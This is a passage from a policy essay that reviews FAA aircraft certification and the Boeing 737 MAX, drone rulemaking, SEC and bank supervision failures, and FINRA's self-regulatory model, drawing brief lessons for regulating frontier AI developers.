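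The company and the FAA first agree on the "certification basis", the list of rules that the design must meet. A new design has to meet the rules in force on the date of the application. If it has a new kind of feature that those rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. A new version of an old aircraft can meet some of the older rules instead, for instance where meeting the latest ones would be impractical or would add little safety.

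The MAX was the twelfth variant of a plane that the FAA first certified in 1967, and its certification basis mixed rules dating from 1967 to 2012. For example, the FAA accepted Boeing's argument that a modern crew alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first, would be impractical and too expensive. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) notes that the 737 is the only Boeing airliner without such a system.

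Next the FAA and the company agree on the "means of compliance", which is how the company will prove that it meets each rule. It may use calculations, laboratory tests, simulator sessions or test flights. The FAA publishes methods it will accept, and companies can propose others. FAA staff record the negotiation over difficult points in "issue papers" and must close every one before the agency grants the certificate.

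The company then carries out the analyses and tests. For each important system, engineers list the ways it could fail and grade the consequences as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Failures with worse consequences must be rarer. A hazardous failure should happen less than about once in 10 million flight hours, and a catastrophic one less than about once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophe. Company pilots fly the test aircraft, and FAA pilots repeat some of the tests.

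A type certificate covers only the design. The company also needs a production certificate to build the aircraft in quantity, and the FAA examines its factories, suppliers and quality controls before issuing one. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

The FAA keeps its authority after a plane enters service. If it finds a defect that other planes of the same type could share, it issues an airworthiness directive, which can require airlines to inspect the planes, repair them or fly them differently. A directive is legally a rule, but in an emergency the FAA can use the good cause exception and issue one within days. A similar order for AI could take effect quickly on models that run on a developer's own servers, but it would be of little use once a developer had published a model for anyone to download.

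### Why manufacturers' engineers act for the FAA

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check all of this work itself. In the 1940s, its predecessor began appointing private engineers to approve technical data, and Congress confirmed the practice in 1950. Manufacturers employed and paid most of these engineers, but the government chose each one, and they dealt directly with government engineers. An expert in electrical systems, for example, might approve a wiring test on the FAA's behalf.

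As aircraft became more complicated, the FAA delegated more certification work to manufacturers. In 1993 Congress's auditors reported that FAA staff had not understood the Boeing 747-400's computerized flight management system well enough to help set its test requirements, so the staff left the approval to Boeing's engineers. Delegation was a practical response to a shortage of experts, but the FAA no longer independently checked the technology it understood least.

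In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorizes a unit inside a company instead of appointing individuals. The company chooses the unit's members, and its managers supervise them. The FAA oversees the unit as a whole and can keep any decision for itself. The FAA hoped this would let its few specialists concentrate on new and risky features. Boeing received its authorization in 2009.

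About 1,500 Boeing employees came to act for the FAA in this way. The FAA office that oversaw them had just 47 employees, World of Aviation reported, and those 47 also had to do the certification work that the FAA had kept. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that staff shortages may have left too few FAA specialists on the MAX, and that some had limited knowledge of key parts of it. It also found that the FAA had very few experts in human factors, the study of how people use machines, although problems in this area are at the core of all recent aviation accidents.

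At first the FAA delegated about a third of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing. By 2016 it had delegated 87 percent, including the plans for the flight controls, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Congress passed a law to encourage still more delegation in October 2018, three weeks before the first MAX crash.

### The software on the 737 MAX

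Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus. The size and position of the MAX's engines changed how it handled, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The nose rose too easily in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s.

MCAS used a sensor on the side of the fuselage that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. When the reading was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

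Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never make. The software activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees. Test flights then showed that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move farther to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the g-force condition, because a slow stall produces no unusual g-force.

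A false reading from one sensor was now enough to set off a large movement. If the pilots corrected the movement but the reading stayed high, MCAS would push the nose down again. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. When the FAA (2021) later reviewed the safety problems of the MAX, it listed the single sensor first and the repeated commands second.

After the redesign, Boeing did not reanalyze how MCAS could fail. It assumed that a pilot would react to a false activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabilizer would move just over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could handle. Moving it the full 2.5 degrees would take about nine seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result "catastrophic".

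The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure to expect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study to support it and traced part of it to 1968. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the event.

The reviewers also questioned how Boeing calculated the probability of an MCAS failure. Boeing classed the worst failure as hazardous, so the probability had to be below one in 10 million. To reach that figure, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by the chance that the plane would be flying in the relevant range of speeds and maneuvers, which it put at one in a thousand. The system could therefore fail as often as once in 10,000 and still pass. The reviewers thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights and did not belong in this calculation.

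### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing had a strong reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing engineer acting for the FAA agreed to the plan. The FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes to the aircraft were significant, and Boeing did not list MCAS among them, as Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*.

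On March 30, 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, hours after two senior Boeing managers had approved the more powerful version of the system. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. One of the managers, chief project engineer Michael Teal, later told House investigators he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

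Courthouse News reported that the FAA's flight-test staff had learned of the change, but its certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they had not. The FAA had at first planned to review MCAS itself. Late in the process it handed the final approval to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020), so Boeing employees approved their own company's safety assessment on the FAA's behalf. Insurance Journal also reported that the FAA's certification engineers first examined the system in detail after the Lion Air crash.

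Boeing's delegates could have warned the FAA. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and another raised concerns after a test flight in June 2016. Their colleagues did not act on these concerns, and neither delegate took them to the FAA. At least four delegates also knew about the ten-second simulator result. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the delegates who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

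Boeing was not required to share the simulator result, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that in some cases the delegates broke no rule by staying silent. An AI law that lets developers choose which test results to submit would leave the same gap. In a $2.5 billion settlement with the Justice Department in 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. A jury acquitted one of them in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other.

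### Two crashes in five months

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air MAX flew to Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor that a mechanic had just installed. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabilizer. The captain did not mention this in the maintenance log. The next day, a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

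Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to stop unwanted stabilizer movement but did not mention MCAS. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA still let the plane fly while Boeing rewrote the software, with a target date of April 12, 2019. On March 10 another faulty sensor set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the plane before the FAA did on March 13. It stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

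### Whether delegation was to blame

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The process was therefore at fault, as well as the people in it. The inspector general also found that Boeing's delegates were not independent enough.

The House report, written by Democratic staff, attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. It documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request, including one about lightning protection on the 787. In a draft FAA survey, 43 percent of the employees who responded said the agency delegated too much. The cases of overruled specialists come close to the kind of proof of capture that Carpenter and Moss ask for. But capture explains less about MCAS, because the engineers who might have objected did not know what the software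 could do.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review was less critical of delegation. Most aviation authorities delegate, and the review's members thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved. The record before the crashes supports them. American airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years, while delegates were doing much of the certification work.

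Its members were more worried that nobody had assessed the aircraft as a whole. The rules for modified aircraft focused on the parts that had changed, and Boeing described MCAS in pieces across many documents and meetings. The chair, Christopher Hart, a former head of the NTSB, warned that a complex system can comply with every rule and still be unsafe. His warning applies even more to frontier models, because their developers often cannot predict how a change in training will affect behavior elsewhere.

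Outdated rules added to the problem. A committee had recommended modernizing the rule on safety assessments long before Boeing applied, but the FAA had not acted, so companies could still use what the reviewers called "geriatric guidance". The FAA finished the update in 2024.

### The 2020 reform and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate important controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each delegate a company selects, and it must review new critical features itself before delegating decisions about them. Managers who pressure delegates can be fined. The act also strengthened staffing in the division that oversees Boeing, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

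The new powers were needed partly because the FAA had been reluctant to punish anyone. In 2017 Boeing discovered that a warning meant to alert pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX planes. A delegate agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing kept delivering the planes without telling airlines. The FAA took no action against its delegates because they had followed their approved process. DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led the House investigation, criticized that response in a 2022 letter. In 2021 the inspector general recommended updating the rule on modified aircraft, and its website still lists that recommendation as open.

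The reform concentrated on design, but the next failure was in manufacturing. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that Boeing workers had removed the plug to make a repair and refitted it without its four bolts. They had not recorded the removal, so nobody inspected the work. The NTSB blamed inadequate training and oversight at Boeing, and also faulted the FAA for not dealing with Boeing's repeated record-keeping failures.

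In 2019, the FAA took over from Boeing the job of issuing the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX, but this did not prevent the failure. A final check cannot easily find bolts missing behind a cabin wall. The FAA responded by capping MAX production at 38 planes a month. This ad hoc measure needed no notice and comment, but the FAA could impose it quickly because the agency already had legal authority over Boeing's factories.

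Boeing has since regained much of its authority. From September 2025 the company and the FAA alternated weeks issuing airworthiness certificates, and their findings were similar. On July 17, 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 planes, as Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. By then the production cap had risen to 47 a month. FAA inspectors are now supposed to spend more time looking for defects earlier in production, which would have been more useful for the door plug. A proposal now before Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could similarly watch a model's development instead of waiting for the finished product.

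### Drones: thousands of exemptions, then a rule

Small drones were cheap, their designs changed quickly, and thousands of businesses wanted to fly them, but the FAA had written its rules for aircraft with a pilot on board. In February 2012 Congress told the FAA to bring civil drones safely into the national airspace by September 30, 2015. Congress also let the FAA permit some commercial flights case by case until the agency issued a rule.

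The FAA granted the first of these exemptions to six film companies in September 2014. Applicants had to identify the existing regulations they could not meet, including a requirement to carry documents on board. Even with an exemption, operators needed a licence to fly conventional aircraft. The FAA sped up the process in 2015 by approving applications that resembled earlier ones, and it had granted more than 5,500 exemptions by the time a general rule took effect.

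The FAA proposed that rule, Part 107, in February 2015 and issued it in June 2016. It took effect that August, four and a half years after the mandate. It let anyone who passed a written test fly a drone weighing less than 55 pounds for business, as long as the drone stayed in sight, generally below 400 feet, and away from bystanders. By the summer of 2018 the FAA had certified more than 100,000 drone pilots.

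The exemptions let some companies start almost two years before the rule and gave the FAA experience with commercial drones. But every applicant had to put time and legal work into its request, and the FAA had to decide similar cases repeatedly. For frontier models, case-by-case decisions would be more manageable because there are only a few developers. The greater danger would be unequal treatment, because without a general rule, officials could set easier conditions for a favored company.

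Under Part 107, operators still needed individual permission to fly a drone beyond their own sight, for example to deliver packages or inspect a long pipeline. In May 2024 Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a rule for these flights and 16 months after publishing the proposal to finish it. The FAA published the proposal, Part 108, in August 2025, about eleven months late. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects such a rule to make these flights routine in emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics.

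A dispute over right of way has made the rule harder to finish. Under the proposal, some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. The FAA reopened public comments on this point in January 2026, and the GAO later found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. OIRA received the final rule on July 10 and was still reviewing it on December 3, four days before the deadline, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The review had lasted almost five months, well beyond the usual 90 days. The FAA is also starting new trials of drones at airports and across borders, as Daleo (2026) reported in *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*. Even if the FAA meets its deadline, the rule will arrive almost fifteen years after Congress first told the agency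 to integrate drones into the airspace.

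## Finance: the SEC and the bank supervisors

The NRC and the FAA decide whether a product is safe before anyone may use it. American financial regulators rarely approve a loan, a share or a trading strategy in advance. Instead they make companies publish information, or they send in examiners to watch how a company is run. Both methods have failed to prevent disasters. Sometimes regulators did not know about the danger, sometimes they knew but lacked the legal power to intervene, and sometimes they could have intervened but did not. A regulator of frontier models could fail in any of these ways, and a stronger statute would prevent only the failures caused by a lack of legal power.

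### Disclosure and enforcement at the SEC

Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the stock market crash of 1929. It regulates mainly by requiring companies to disclose information. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business and its risks, publish audited accounts every year, and report major events, such as the departure of its chief executive, within four business days. SEC staff review these filings and ask for corrections, but they do not judge whether the shares are a good investment, so a company with poor prospects may sell shares if it describes those prospects honestly.

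When SEC lawyers suspect fraud, they can demand documents and testimony. The commission can then sue for fines, recover illegal profits and bar people from running public companies. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks fines, so the SEC must bring those cases in federal court rather than before its own judges. An AI agency that wanted to fine developers could face the same limit.

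Disclosure works best when the people at risk can read the information and avoid the risk. Investors can refuse to buy a share, but a dangerous AI model could harm people who never chose to use it.

### How examiners supervise a bank

Banks get closer attention because a failing bank can damage other banks and the government insures most deposits. Three federal agencies share the work: the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Their examiners are allowed to see any of a bank's records. They keep most of what they find secret, partly because bad news could start a run.

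The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank describes how bank supervision works. A large bank has a dedicated team of supervisors, who write a plan for the year based on the bank's risks. The team meets managers weekly, monthly or quarterly and reads the bank's internal risk reports. It also examines single subjects, such as how the bank would raise cash in an emergency. In a "horizontal" examination, supervisors ask several banks the same questions and compare the answers. Horizontal examinations would suit frontier AI, where each developer otherwise chooses its own tests.

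If examiners find a problem, they write to the bank's board. A "matter requiring attention" (MRA) is a problem the bank must fix within a reasonable time, and a "matter requiring immediate attention" (MRIA) is more urgent. The bank replies with a plan, and examiners close the matter once they are satisfied that the problem is fixed. Examiners also rate the bank. The best-known scale, CAMELS, runs from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) and covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

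A bank that does not improve can expect a memorandum of understanding, a written but informal agreement to fix its problems. The next step is a formal order, which is public and enforceable in court. Supervisors can also fine a bank, remove its executives or limit its business. In 2018, for example, the Fed barred Wells Fargo from growing until it fixed its controls. It lifted the limit in June 2025.

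### Derivatives: the inquiry Congress stopped

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates derivatives that trade on exchanges. By the 1990s, banks were arranging far larger amounts of derivatives privately with their clients. These "over-the-counter" contracts helped bankrupt Orange County, California, in 1994, and no regulator had complete information about who owed what to whom.

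In a paper published on May 7, 1998, CFTC chair Brooksley Born asked whether dealers in private derivatives should keep records, disclose more or hold more capital. The paper proposed no rules, but that same day Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Fed Chair Alan Greenspan and SEC Chair Arthur Levitt issued a joint statement expressing "grave concerns", and they soon asked Congress to stop the CFTC. They had a serious legal argument, because courts would not enforce certain futures contracts made outside an exchange. If the CFTC suggested that private derivatives were futures, anyone losing money on one might try to get out of paying. Greenspan also believed that professional dealers would police one another.

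That September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which held derivatives with a face value of more than $1 trillion, nearly collapsed. The New York Fed brought together 14 banks and brokers to rescue it. Congress nevertheless barred the CFTC from regulating private derivatives for six months, and Born left office in 1999. In December 2000 the Commodity Futures Modernization Act removed most of these contracts from the CFTC's authority and sharply limited the SEC's.

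The market then grew from about $95 trillion in face value at the end of 2000 to over $600 trillion by mid-2008. The insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a borrower's failure to pay, without setting aside enough money to honor them. The government committed about $182 billion to keep AIG from failing. AIG's federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, mainly oversaw savings banks and missed the danger. SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority* recounts that by then SEC Chair Christopher Cox was asking Congress for authority over the swaps market.

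CFTC rules would not have prevented the 2008 crisis, which began with bad mortgages. But with even a duty to keep and report records, regulators would have seen how much AIG owed. The three officials could have removed the legal uncertainty by asking Congress to declare existing contracts valid while the CFTC's inquiry continued. Congress instead took away both the power to regulate and the main reason for any agency to study the market.

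### The SEC's voluntary program for investment banks

In 2004 the SEC offered to supervise the parent companies of five big investment banks, a job that no statute had given it. The banks were Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The SEC already regulated their stockbroking subsidiaries, but nobody supervised the parent companies, and the European Union was about to require such supervision. If a parent company agreed to SEC supervision, its stockbroking subsidiary could use its own risk models to calculate how much capital it needed. All five accepted.

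Bear Stearns ran out of cash in March 2008 and had to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase with the Fed's help. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that SEC staff had seen many of the warning signs but had not made the firm reduce its mortgage holdings or its debt. Staff knew before Bear Stearns joined the program that its holdings of mortgage securities had exceeded its own internal limits. They also knew that it had borrowed heavily, that its risk managers sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages, and that it was not updating its models as conditions changed.

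The SEC had also been lax about procedure. It approved Bear Stearns for the program before finishing its inspection, and it let the banks' internal auditors do risk-control checks that the rule assigned to outside auditors. But Bear Stearns met the program's capital and liquidity requirements until it collapsed, so the requirements themselves were probably inadequate.

The inspector general's description shows that brokers could already choose an alternative to the rule limiting their debts to 15 times their capital, which critics often accuse the SEC of abolishing. The inspector general did not claim that poor supervision caused the collapse.

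Cox ended the program on September 26, 2008, saying the crisis had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work" (American Banker, *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*). He argued that the banks could leave whenever they liked and that no statute let the SEC require their parent companies to hold more capital. By then the SEC had no banks left to supervise under the program. Lehman was bankrupt, Bank of America was buying Merrill Lynch, and the remaining two had become bank holding companies under the Fed.

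Cox's explanation is only partly convincing. The SEC lacked firm legal power over the parent companies, but it could have threatened to withdraw the favorable capital treatment, and the inspector general found that staff missed chances to press Bear Stearns hard. Negotiated testing of frontier models would have the same weakness, because officials who depend on a company's consent have a reason not to ask for anything that might make it leave.

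### Madoff and the inexperienced examiners

The SEC had full legal power over Bernard Madoff, a New York investment manager who for decades paid earlier clients with later clients' money. The agency received complaints about him from 1992 and carried out five examinations and investigations, but it did not discover the fraud until he confessed in December 2008. By then his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist.

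ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says* summarizes the inspector general's 450-page report, which blamed inexperienced staff. Stabroek News' *Blistering report faults SEC for Madoff misses* (2009) adds that investigators caught Madoff in lies but did not follow up. In 2006 Madoff gave them his account number at the Depository Trust Company, which keeps records of share ownership. One inquiry to the company would have shown he was hardly trading. Madoff was "astonished" that nobody made it, according to Benefits Canada.

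Madoff's reputation also protected him. A senior examiner reminded a junior colleague that he was a "very well-connected, powerful, person", according to Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*. The SEC evidently misjudged its own investigators too. It later promoted one of the examiners partly for his work on Madoff, and gave a lawyer on the case its highest performance rating, partly for understanding the case's complex issues.

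Relying on a developer's own test results could mislead AI examiners in much the same way. They would need the skill to repeat some of the tests, and they could check a developer's account of a training run against the records of the company that rented out the chips.

### Dodd-Frank: hundreds of rules at once

Congress responded to the financial crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The act brought most private derivatives under the CFTC and the SEC, twelve years after Born's paper. It also created a consumer protection agency and ordered tighter supervision of large banks, but it left most of the details to regulators. The law firm Davis Polk counted nearly 400 required rules, many due within a year or eighteen months.

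By the act's third anniversary, about 280 of the deadlines had passed, and the agencies had missed roughly three in five of them. After five years they had finished a little under two-thirds of the required rules. The CFTC, one of the faster agencies, completed most of its derivatives rules by 2013. But the SEC did not finish a rule on recovering executives' bonuses after accounting errors until October 2022, more than twelve years after the act. Regulators proposed a rule on bankers' pay, due in April 2011, three times, but did not finish it under the Obama or Biden administrations.

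Some of the delay came from agencies having to agree on joint rules. Five agencies worked on the "Volcker rule", which restricts banks from trading on their own account, and they adopted it more than two years late. Lawsuits also slowed the SEC. In 2011 a federal appeals court threw out its rule helping shareholders nominate directors because the judges thought the SEC had analyzed the costs and benefits poorly. The SEC then put more work into the economic analysis of its rules.

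These delays fit the evidence that deadlines speed agencies up without ensuring that they finish on time. An agency that misses a deadline usually faces no penalty beyond a court order to hurry. Congress has sometimes been stricter, as in a 1984 hazardous waste law that automatically banned dumping certain wastes on land if the EPA missed its deadline for writing standards. An AI statute could similarly include basic safety requirements that apply until the agency replaces them.

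### The flash crash and the audit trail

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 percent and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Some shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent. Automated trading had spread across many exchanges, and regulators could not quickly find out who had made which trades.

Staff of the SEC and the CFTC needed almost five months to reconstruct the crash. They concluded that a large investor had begun using a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, and then many buyers withdrew. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing fake orders that contributed to the crash. The regulators' report had not mentioned him, and economists still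 disagree about how much he mattered.

At the time of the 2010 flash crash, the SEC had no single record of orders in the stock market. Three weeks later it proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that would follow every order from the customer to the final trade. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012. It required the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to agree on a plan for the system, then design and build it. The SEC approved their plan in November 2016. They dropped their first contractor in 2019 after it missed its deadline. Brokers began reporting in June 2020, and the system was largely complete in 2024.

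The project was technically hard, since the database takes in hundreds of billions of records a day. But much of the delay came from arguments over who would pay and how to protect customers' personal data. Both arguments continued into 2025. In February the SEC stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers, and in July a federal appeals court threw out its plan for dividing the cost.

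The SEC approved a simpler safeguard within five weeks. Under exchange rules approved in June 2010, trading in a large company's shares paused if the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Exchanges could apply the pause without knowing who was trading or why the price had moved. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to be able to halt a model long before anyone can fully explain its behavior.

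### Silicon Valley Bank: 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and the investors who fund them. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It put much of its new deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. The next day customers withdrew over $40 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, and California's regulator closed it that morning.

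The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its 2023 review states that SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The Fed had rated the bank's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022.

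They were firmer about other problems. In November 2021 they issued six findings on how SVB would raise cash. In May 2022 they told SVB that its board, risk management and internal audit all had serious weaknesses. They lowered its ratings that August, which normally leads to a memorandum of understanding. Staff spent more than seven months drafting one, while customers withdrew tens of billions of dollars, and had not finished it when SVB failed.

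SVB also made its risks look smaller than they were. In April 2022 it was breaching its own limit on interest-rate risk, so it changed its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits. AI developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and an examiner should likewise be suspicious if a developer revises a threshold just as a model is about to cross it.

The Fed assigned supervisors according to a bank's size. While SVB had less than $100 billion in assets, about eight people supervised it, and the hours they spent on it fell as it grew. It crossed that threshold in 2021, and the Fed approved a team of 20. The new team needed time to learn about the bank and was reluctant to contradict the good ratings its predecessors had just given. From 2016 to 2022, the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent while the industry's assets grew by 37 percent. If a law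 covered AI developers only above some amount of computing power, a company might likewise cross the threshold before its examiners understood its models.

### Why the supervisors waited

The Fed's 2023 review, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr, partly blamed policy. A 2018 statute had loosened the rules for medium-sized banks, and the Fed's changes delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Staff also said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more proof before acting. In 2021, for instance, they dropped a planned agreement on SVB's computer systems because they thought policymakers would not support it.

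Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor, objected that Barr's review "was the product of one board member" (Central Banking, *Fed's Bowman questions Barr's bank failures report*). After she succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, she had the Fed commission a new review from the consulting firm Starling. Its first findings, in September 2026, were that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022, and that the 2018 changes did not cause supervisors' delay. Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026) reports that Starling instead blamed a long-standing fear of acting without certainty and confusion over who could decide.

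Starling's second report, published on November 30, traced the failure to the division of authority between the Fed's Board in Washington and its regional Reserve Banks. Three of the four people who had led supervision described the job as executive, while one thought the authority was shared, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

Bowman commissioned the new review after publicly rejecting the old one. Campbell (2026) reported doubts about the new review's neutrality in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*, and noted in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that its first report mostly reassessed three earlier government reviews. Still, both investigations found that supervisors kept collecting evidence when they should have acted. The 2018 changes probably made this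 worse, since staff themselves described the pressure. The Fed nevertheless had the legal power to issue a formal order throughout 2022, though regional supervisors needed approval from the Board's staff to use it. More authority would not have helped, but a deadline for escalating unresolved findings, with one official clearly responsible for meeting it, might have.

### Supervision and staffing in 2025 and 2026

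Bowman has told examiners to concentrate on risks that could make a bank fail and to spend less time on paperwork. The Fed published principles saying this in October 2025. It then began reviewing its open MRAs, intending to turn the less important ones into nonbinding observations, according to JD Supra's *Regulatory Realignment* (2026). In a July 2026 speech published by the Federal Reserve, Bowman said SVB showed that "more findings do not equal better supervision".

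SVB's supervisory findings partly support Bowman. Of the 31 findings, more than a third concerned computer systems and data security, and only one dealt with interest rates. But the May 2022 findings about SVB's board and risk managers were among the most important warnings the Fed gave, and examiners might now hesitate to press such points if a bank's finances still looked sound. Bowman replies that examiners will continue to issue findings on nonfinancial risks where appropriate, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Vice Chair Details Plan to Tailor Bank Regulation and Supervision*.

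The Fed now sends senior officials a monthly report on unresolved concerns, which should make it harder for a draft agreement to sit for seven months. It is also regrouping supervision into five regions, each under one leader, and plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). The Fed is also cutting staff. In October 2025 Bowman announced that the Board's supervision and regulation division would shrink by about 30 percent, to around 350 people, by the end of 2026. The FDIC had announced plans that spring to cut about a fifth of its workforce.

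The SEC shrank too, from about 5,000 employees to about 4,200 in the year to May 2025, mostly through resignations and buyouts. It also reversed a reform from the Madoff period. Since 2009 its enforcement director had been able to open formal investigations, which give staff the power to demand documents, without a vote by the commissioners. In March 2025 the commissioners took that power back, saying they wanted investigations to match their priorities more closely. This gives them more control over staff but adds a step before investigators can compel a suspect to answer.

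## Industry-funded self-regulation: FINRA and the plan to copy it for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers alongside the SEC. It writes rules for brokers, inspects their firms and can put them out of business, and the brokers pay for it. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies backed a similar body for frontier models. With industry funding, such a body could hire experts whom the government cannot afford, and because it would be private, it could change its tests without years of rulemaking. But FINRA gets its power from a federal statute and from the SEC, and the body that AI companies are planning would have no such backing.

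### How FINRA works

In the 1930s thousands of small dealers traded shares outside the stock exchanges, too many for the new SEC to watch. The Maloney Act of 1938 let dealers form associations that would register with the SEC and discipline their own members. The main one, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), registered in 1939. Membership was voluntary, but members could refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so most dealers had a strong reason to join. In 1983 Congress required almost every broker that deals with the public to belong. The NASD became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

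FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers. The firms pay it fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. They also elect some of its board, but governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it.

FINRA's staff draft a rule, its board approves it, and FINRA files it with the SEC. The SEC publishes most proposals for comment and has at most 240 days to decide on them. If it misses the deadline, the rule takes effect automatically. This process is much faster than most agency rulemaking, though the 240 days don't include FINRA's drafting time. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself.

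FINRA examines every firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. It can demand documents and testimony from its members, and it can bar a broker who refuses. A panel decides the cases FINRA brings. The panel usually consists of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The losing side can appeal to a council within FINRA, and a broker who loses there can go to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court. Penalties range from fines to expulsion, which usually ends a brokerage's business because the law requires brokerages to be members.

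### FINRA's record

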